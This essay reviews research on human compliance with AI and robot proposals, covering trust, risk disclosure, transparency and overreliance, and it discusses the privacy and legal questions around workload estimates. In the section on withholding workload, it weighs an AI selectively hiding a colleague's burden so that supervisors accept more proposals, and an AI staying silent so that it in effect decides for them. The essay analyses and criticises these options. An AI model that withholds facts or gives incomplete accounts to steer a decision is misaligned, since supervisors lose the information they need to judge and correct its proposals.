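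To show that trust causes acceptance, researchers would have to change trust without changing what students could lose from the transfer, for instance by giving some students a better record of the robot's past requests. Testing whether perceived risk affects acceptance would require changing the risk while keeping the robot's record the same. Collecting ratings before each decision would show whether students formed these views before deciding, but the questions might make them more cautious.

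### Disclosing risks to a ship

The same research team's ship-maintenance experiment is more informative about ratings, because one of its comparisons changes only the information about risk. In it, 39 students judged an AI's proposals to reschedule maintenance. The screens they saw added information about the AI's reliability, about risks to equipment and logistics, or about both.

Simon predicted that reliability information would raise compliance and that risk information, alone or with reliability information, would lower it.

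The table gives odds ratios for the students' ratings of trust in the AI's message and of perceived risk. The baseline for both rows is the screen that added only reliability information.

| Information added to the screen | Trust in the message | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and risk | 0.39 (*p* < .05) | 4.73 (*p* < .001) |
| Risk only | 0.26 (*p* = .001) | 6.02 (*p* < .001) |

The first row is the useful comparison because both screens show the AI's reliability and only one adds the risks. The odds ratios presumably compare the odds of a rating above a given point on the scale. If 60% of trust ratings were above that point with reliability information alone, an odds ratio of 0.39 would reduce the share to about 37%. If 30% of risk ratings were above a given point, an odds ratio of 4.73 would raise the share to about 67%.

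Dividing the second row by the first gives an estimate of the effect of removing the reliability information while still showing the risks, which is about 0.67 for trust (0.26 / 0.39) and 1.27 for perceived risk (6.02 / 4.73). The researchers did not report a test of these differences. The reliability information seems to have mattered less than the risk information, possibly because the students already knew how accurate the AI was.

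The list of risks unsurprisingly made students perceive more risk, but it also lowered their trust in the message. The fall in trust is harder to explain, because a warning about equipment or logistics does not make a 90% accurate AI less accurate. Students may have thought less of an AI that proposed a change while listing what could go wrong. They may also have taken the trust question to mean whether they would follow this particular proposal.

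This complicates the researchers' explanation of the workshop result. If bad news lowers trust, people may refuse because they trust the AI less, even though trust influences their decisions as strongly as before. An analysis that treats the workload message purely as a change in the situation would not distinguish this from people refusing because trust has lost its influence.

Simon and colleagues report that compliance dropped when the AI disclosed its environmental projections in highly critical situations. They also report that trust predicted decisions and that perceived risk moderated this effect. This supports the general idea that trust and perceived risk interact. But a moderator can strengthen an effect as well as weaken it, so the workshop explanation also needs evidence that trust influenced decisions less as perceived risk rose.

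As in the workshop, students who accepted proposals reported more trust and less risk than those who refused (*p* < .001 for both). Students also gave these ratings after each decision, so the same doubts about cause apply.

One result doesn't fit well with the idea that perceived risk was the main cause of refusals. Students perceived more risk when a proposal's criticality was moderate than when it was high (odds ratio 3.21, *p* < .005), but the reported fall in compliance occurred when criticality was high. The researchers may have reversed the labels in one of the reports, or students may have thought it safer to change the date for a critical part than for an ordinary one. The risk result also averages all three kinds of screen, so the pattern could differ where the AI disclosed the risks.

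The experiment shows that people can become less willing to accept an AI's proposal after learning of a risk that burdens no colleague, so such an effect does not require concern for fairness to a person. Reasoned refusal could easily explain the result, because a risk to equipment is a reason to keep the original date. Closer scrutiny could also explain it. Fairness may still have played a part in the workshop, where a person would have borne the burden.

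### Asking people why they complied

Researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people why they would or wouldn't comply with a robot, and deliberately avoided mentioning trust. In each of three scenarios, a person meets an unfamiliar robot. In the first, a fire alarm is sounding and the robot asks the person to follow it. In the second, it asks for a driving licence or other identification. In the third, it claims that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable.

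In the first of three pilot studies, 46 people watched videos of two robots and were then interviewed. In the second, 50 people ranked assurances the robot might give. In the third, another 50 considered how knowing who had deployed the robot would affect their decision. In this group, 94% would have followed the robot during the fire, but only 26% would have handed over identification and 32% would have unplugged the cable.

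Compliance was high in the fire, but many of the explanations participants gave had little to do with trust. One participant wrote "my only option is to follow", and another preferred to take a chance on the robot rather than risk being in a fire. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that people in great danger may feel they have no choice, so their compliance does not imply trust.

Risk weakens the link between trust and behaviour in this case, as the order-picking researchers propose, but compliance was very high. The effect of risk depends on which option seems risky. People may follow a robot they don't trust during a fire because refusing is dangerous, whereas in the workshop, accepting could disrupt a colleague's work, so they may refuse a robot they do trust. A general measure of "perceived risk" doesn't distinguish the two situations.

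In the identification scenario, people who refused worried about what would happen after they handed over their details. Their refusals resemble reasoned decisions more than judgements of the robot's reliability. When participants learned that a specialist such as a security guard had deployed the robot, the share who would comply rose from 26% to 38%, and in the cable scenario it rose from 32% to 44%. But the assurance also reminded some participants that the robot could be lying. Evidently, reassuring information as well as bad news can prompt scrutiny.

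People's stated reasons may differ from what caused their decisions. Some interviewed participants invented a job for the robot, such as checking that visitors were allowed in the building. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspect that this helped the participants justify a choice they had already made or wanted to make. The decisions were also hypothetical, and none of the robots reported a colleague's workload.

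A repeat of the order-picking experiment would still benefit from open questions. Simon's team did something similar in the ship study by asking students which information they had mainly used. A supervisor who refuses a transfer could explain why before seeing any question about trust, risk or fairness. If she mentions the lost minutes, and also accepts the transfer when the colleague doesn't need the stock until tomorrow, her answer and behaviour both suggest a reasoned refusal. If she mentions them but refuses in both cases, something else probably led her to refuse.

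## Telling better decisions from mere refusal

A supervisor may have a sensible reason for refusing a transfer and still be wrong to refuse it, for instance if the warehouse was empty and the robot's order went out late. To find out whether a disclosure helped, an experimenter needs to know which proposals people should have accepted, as well as how many people accepted.

### One acceptance rate, very different decisions

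In an invented example, an AI makes 100 proposals, of which 60 are justified. Without a disclosure, people accept 80% of the justified proposals and 80% of the unjustified ones. They decide 56 cases correctly, because they accept 48 justified proposals and reject 8 unjustified ones. A disclosure then lowers the number of accepted proposals from 80 to 45.

| | Justified proposals accepted (of 60) | Unjustified proposals accepted (of 40) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
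|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 48 | 32 | 80 | 56 |
| Disclosure, people refuse selectively | 43 | 2 | 45 | 81 |
| Disclosure, people refuse indiscriminately | 27 | 18 | 45 | 49 |

The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, but the disclosure greatly improves decisions in one and makes them worse in the other. People who accept 45 proposals could make as few as 5 correct decisions (if they accept all 40 unjustified proposals and only 5 justified ones) or as many as 85 (if all 45 are justified).

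Describing appropriate compliance therefore requires two rates: the share of justified proposals that people accept and the share of unjustified proposals that they reject. These are 72% and 95% when people refuse selectively, but 45% and 55% when they refuse indiscriminately. Tatasciore and colleagues call rejecting correct advice *disuse* and accepting incorrect advice *misuse*. An experimenter who measured only misuse would count the indiscriminate refusals as a success, because rejection of unjustified proposals rose from 20% to 55%. But these people accept 45% of both kinds of proposal, so they cannot tell them apart and have only become more reluctant to accept any.

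The number of correct decisions is also an incomplete measure, because it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Compared with no disclosure, indiscriminate refusal leads to 21 more wrong refusals and 14 fewer wrong acceptances. It therefore does less harm overall if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.5 times (21 / 14) as harmful as a wrong refusal.

### What an experiment must record

The experimenter has to decide in advance which proposals are justified. The order-picking robot's requests could be unfounded, so the drop in acceptance when a colleague was busier may have meant better decisions or worse ones. Even a well-founded request can be unjustified. If the warehouse is empty, the robot needs its colleague's stock, but the transfer may still take the colleague more time than it saves.

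An AI can also make a justified proposal from a wrong estimate. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), people used a snow forecast to decide whether to close a school, which should close if 6 inches fall. If the forecast is 4 inches and 6 fall, people who follow it keep the school open when it should close. If the forecast is 3 inches and 5 fall, the error is just as large, but keeping the school open is still correct. Software can likewise misjudge how busy a nurse is without making a bad proposal, so the experimenter has to classify the proposals, not the estimates behind them.

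The experiment must record every decision on justified and unjustified proposals, with and without the disclosure. This is necessary because, in Behzad and colleagues' income task, low accuracy figures reduced compliance with wrong advice while high ones increased it. The experiment also needs enough unjustified proposals to measure misuse. If only 2 of 40 proposals are unjustified, one decision changes a participant's misuse rate by 50 percentage points.

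The effect of a disclosure also depends on how people behave without it. Pharmer and colleagues summarize an earlier version of their ship experiment, in which students followed an aid 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time. The ships missed each other by more than twice the distance when students followed the aid than when they didn't. These students already rejected too much good advice, so a warning that made them generally more reluctant would probably have made the ships less safe. The same warning might help a group that accepts nearly all advice.

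Trust ratings can't replace a record of what people decided. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories watch simulated models identify letters, and told half of them which letter a model was better at identifying. The disclosure had no effect on trust ratings. The groups were small and participants never had to act on a model's answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would change decisions.

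### Transparency and overreliance

Following an AI when it is wrong is often called overreliance, but here it is called inappropriate compliance. The broadest evidence on how transparency affects it comes from *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), which pooled the results of earlier experiments. The effect sizes that Short reports from this meta-analysis are probably in standard deviations. Positive values mean that transparency increased the measure.

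| Measure | All tasks | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Dependence rose most when the automation failed, which is when people should depend on it less. Errors also fell in those cases, but by less than half as much as in routine tasks. More dependence on failing automation should normally cause more errors, so the two figures may come from different sets of experiments. The averages also combine several kinds of transparency, including, as Pharmer and colleagues note, the raw data behind the advice, the automation's confidence and instructions about its algorithm. These averages can't be used to predict what happens when an AI admits an omission or reports that a colleague is busy.

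The evidence on proposals is narrower but more relevant. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened more than 1,500 papers and found 17 suitable experiments on safety-critical work, six of which had people respond to an AI's proposals. Three of the six found that people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones when the AI was more transparent, and a fourth found no effect. None of the six found a change in mental workload. In one of the six, airline pilots checked the proposed plans less when the system was more transparent, which saves time but is dangerous if a plan is bad.

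All 17 experiments compared less information with more, so they can't separate the effect of bad news from that of additional information. Only one experiment, about a self-driving car, used Lyons's scheme. Twelve had participants who were not experts in the work, mostly students or local residents.

Other results are less encouraging. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their earlier experiments, transparency helped people distinguish good advice from bad but also made them more inclined to agree. Most of the gain came from accepting correct advice rather than rejecting wrong advice. They also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from good advice.

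### Showing people the situation itself

Overreliance fell more clearly in two studies that showed people the *task context*, or facts about the situation the AI was judging. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) ran two experiments with 90 participants each. Participants acted as the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe.

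A computer generated a landing path, and every participant saw six charts of its likely speed, heating and other properties. Each chose to land or abort, learned what the computer recommended, and could then change the decision. Some had also seen the context beforehand (satellite positions, dust storms and the craft's angle of entry).

The computer was always right in one experiment and right 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under particular weather conditions that participants had to discover for themselves. With the less reliable computer, context did not significantly change how often people agreed with the recommendations overall (*p* = .08), but it significantly reduced agreement with wrong recommendations (*p* < .001), which fell towards 40%.

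An overall agreement rate can hide such an improvement. Suppose, using made-up rates close to these results, that context raises agreement with correct recommendations from 90% to 95% and lowers agreement with wrong ones from 60% to 40%. If the computer is right 60% of the time, overall agreement falls only from 78% to 73%, but the share of correct decisions rises from 70% to 81%.

The context may not account for all of the improvement. Participants who saw it also had to judge whether conditions were risky, and then learned the computer's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct. The extra thought or the computer's assessment could have contributed. With the less reliable computer, participants who saw the context also reported more effort and mental demand.

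*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used the same task to compare context with explanations. Each explanation was a single sentence, for example that the heating and acceleration looked risky. The study used data from 180 people, and the data for those who saw only context, or neither context nor an explanation, came from the earlier experiments. The computer was again right 60% of the time. People decided correctly about 70% of the time with neither context nor an explanation, and about 80% of the time with context, an explanation or both. The differences among those last three groups were not significant.

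Participants who saw only the explanation switched to the computer's choice slightly more often than those who saw context. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context protects people better against overreliance, but their evidence is weak. Their significance test compared all four groups at once, so it doesn't establish a difference between context and explanation. The *p*-value they report (< .0001) also doesn't match their test statistic, which implies about .02.

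A nurse's number of patients is task context too. These studies give some reason to expect that a manager who sees this number will reject more bad proposals without rejecting many more good ones. But the facts about Mars were accurate, did not describe anyone's condition, and came before the recommendation. A workload estimate that arrives with a proposal may be wrong, and it gives the manager less chance to form her own view first.

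Facts about the situation may also help more than a general instruction to be careful. In the experiment in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. The message did not improve their decisions, but more information about the aid's reasoning did.

### Withhold the workload, disclose it, or make no proposal

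Suppose an AI has a proposal that would add work for a colleague it knows is overloaded. It could make the proposal without mentioning her workload, make it and disclose her workload, or not make it. None of the experiments above compared these options, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

The best argument for withholding the workload is that the supervisor may count it twice. In the earlier example, a necessary transfer saved 10 minutes and took 7 minutes of a busy colleague's time. If such a transfer is 90% likely to be necessary, the team gains 2 minutes on average. If the AI has already allowed for the colleague's 7 minutes, a supervisor who subtracts them again will refuse a good proposal. The workload estimate may also be wrong, and a false report of overload could cause an unnecessary refusal.

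The AI could prevent people from counting the workload twice by disclosing it and adding that the proposal already accounts for it. That assurance would have been false for the order-picking robot, which looked only at its own stock.

If the AI withholds the colleague's workload, the supervisor also has a harder time telling good proposals from bad ones. Suppose a transfer is only 50% likely to be necessary. The team loses an average of 2 minutes if the colleague is busy, but gains an average of 2 if she is less busy and the transfer takes only 3 minutes of her time. If the two situations are equally common, a supervisor who knows the workload can accept only the good transfers, and the team gains an average of 1 minute per request. A supervisor who doesn't know it might accept every request, and the team would gain nothing on average. Withholding the workload could therefore double the AI's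 acceptance rate while eliminating the benefit to the team.

The tactic may not work for long either. If the AI mentions workload only when a colleague has time to spare, an observant supervisor will learn that silence means the colleague is busy. She may then refuse even when the AI is silent only because it has no estimate. She may also trust the AI less once she finds out what it hid. A one-hour experiment would probably miss these effects. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, calls for studies that follow teams over time in their real setting.

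There is also the moral objection that the colleague bears the burden of an approval the supervisor might have refused had she known the facts, and that the supervisor remains responsible for it. An AI that never reports anyone's workload, heavy or light, is easier to defend, because its silence protects privacy and isn't a way to steer the decision.

Disclosure leaves the decision with someone who may know things the AI does not. A ward manager might know that another nurse is about to arrive, or that the patients in the second bay can't wait. But she may also treat every report of overload as a veto.

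A designer can reduce this risk by having the AI disclose the likely consequence. "This would delay the medication round in bay 2 by about 10 minutes" is easier to weigh against a benefit than "the nurse in bay 2 is overloaded". The software could also show workloads before it makes a proposal, as in the Mars task. Letting the manager request the information may not help much. In two experiments reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people who could choose how much information to see made no better use of the automation than people who couldn't.

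An AI is clearly right not to propose a transfer when the harm to the colleague would exceed the benefit even if the transfer were certain to be necessary. If the transfer would take 12 minutes of her time and save at most 10, nothing the supervisor could find out about the warehouse would justify it. Asking would only take up the supervisor's attention and might make the robot seem inconsiderate. An AI that stays silent also doesn't have to reveal anyone's workload.

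At 7 minutes against 10, the decision depends on whether the transfer is necessary, and a supervisor who has just been to the warehouse knows this better than a robot that never checks. If the robot stays silent, it in effect refuses on her behalf, and she can't correct a wrong workload estimate that she never sees. She may also take the silence to mean that no order is at risk, which is an error of reliance rather than compliance.

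An AI that withholds some proposals also makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret. In the example of 100 proposals, suppose the AI withholds 30 of the 40 unjustified ones and 10 of the 60 justified ones. If people accept 80% of the remaining 60 proposals, they accept 40 justified and 8 unjustified ones. The acceptance rate is still 80%, but the right outcome now occurs in 72 of the 100 cases instead of 56. The experimenter needs a record of what the AI withheld to detect this improvement, or the 10 justified proposals that nobody saw.

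A designer could also have the AI give the facts without recommending anything. The robot might report that it is three gearboxes short and that its colleague has six gearboxes and four orders waiting. *Deciphering automation transparency* presents the argument that adding a recommendation may reduce people's control over the decision and encourage them to follow the automation uncritically. But without one, the supervisor has to work out a solution herself, which may be impractical if she is busy too.

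### The privacy of the colleague

The colleague gains nothing from a disclosure that leads a manager to approve more work for her, and she may not know it was made. A manager who sees repeated reports that a nurse is overloaded may conclude that the nurse is slow, even if she has the sickest patients. If the software stores the reports, they could affect a performance review or promotion decision. Nurses may also change their behaviour. If managers spare anyone who appears overloaded, nurses have a reason to look busy, and a nurse who works quickly and calmly will get the additional patients.

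Some methods of estimating workload reveal much more about a nurse than others. A count of patients per nurse uses information the manager probably already has. Pupil measurements record an involuntary reaction that the nurse can't easily control, and the same equipment might reveal other things about her. The manager can be told that a nurse is overloaded without seeing the measurements or their history.

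The European Union's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's body or behaviour. The Act's introductory notes list anger, happiness and shame as examples of emotions and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, but they do not mention mental workload.

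On this reading, the ban does not cover software that counts patients or open tasks, because such software neither uses biometric data nor infers emotions. Software that estimates mental effort from pupil size does use biometric data, so whether the ban covers it depends on whether overload is an emotion. Overload seems closer to fatigue than to anger, which suggests that the ban does not apply, but the text does not settle this. Software that detected frustration or fear, as Lyons imagined for his robot, would be much more likely to fall under the ban unless it served a medical or safety purpose. A designer who includes frustration in a workload score, as the NASA-TLX questionnaire does, could therefore violate the ban if the software infers that frustration from a worker's face or voice.

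Other rules may still apply to workload estimates outside the ban. Under the Act, some systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance, are high-risk. Ward software that moves nurses based on how each is coping could be one of these. EU data protection law also covers workload records that identify a nurse, even if they show only how many patients she has.

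If the software tells the manager the consequence of a proposal instead of the nurse's condition, the manager learns less about her, but a delay in bay 2 still points to whoever works there. The software could instead ask the nurse whether she can take another patient and pass on only her answer. She would then control what the manager learns and could correct a wrong estimate before it influenced the decision. But the question would interrupt her when she may be busiest, and she might feel unable to say no.
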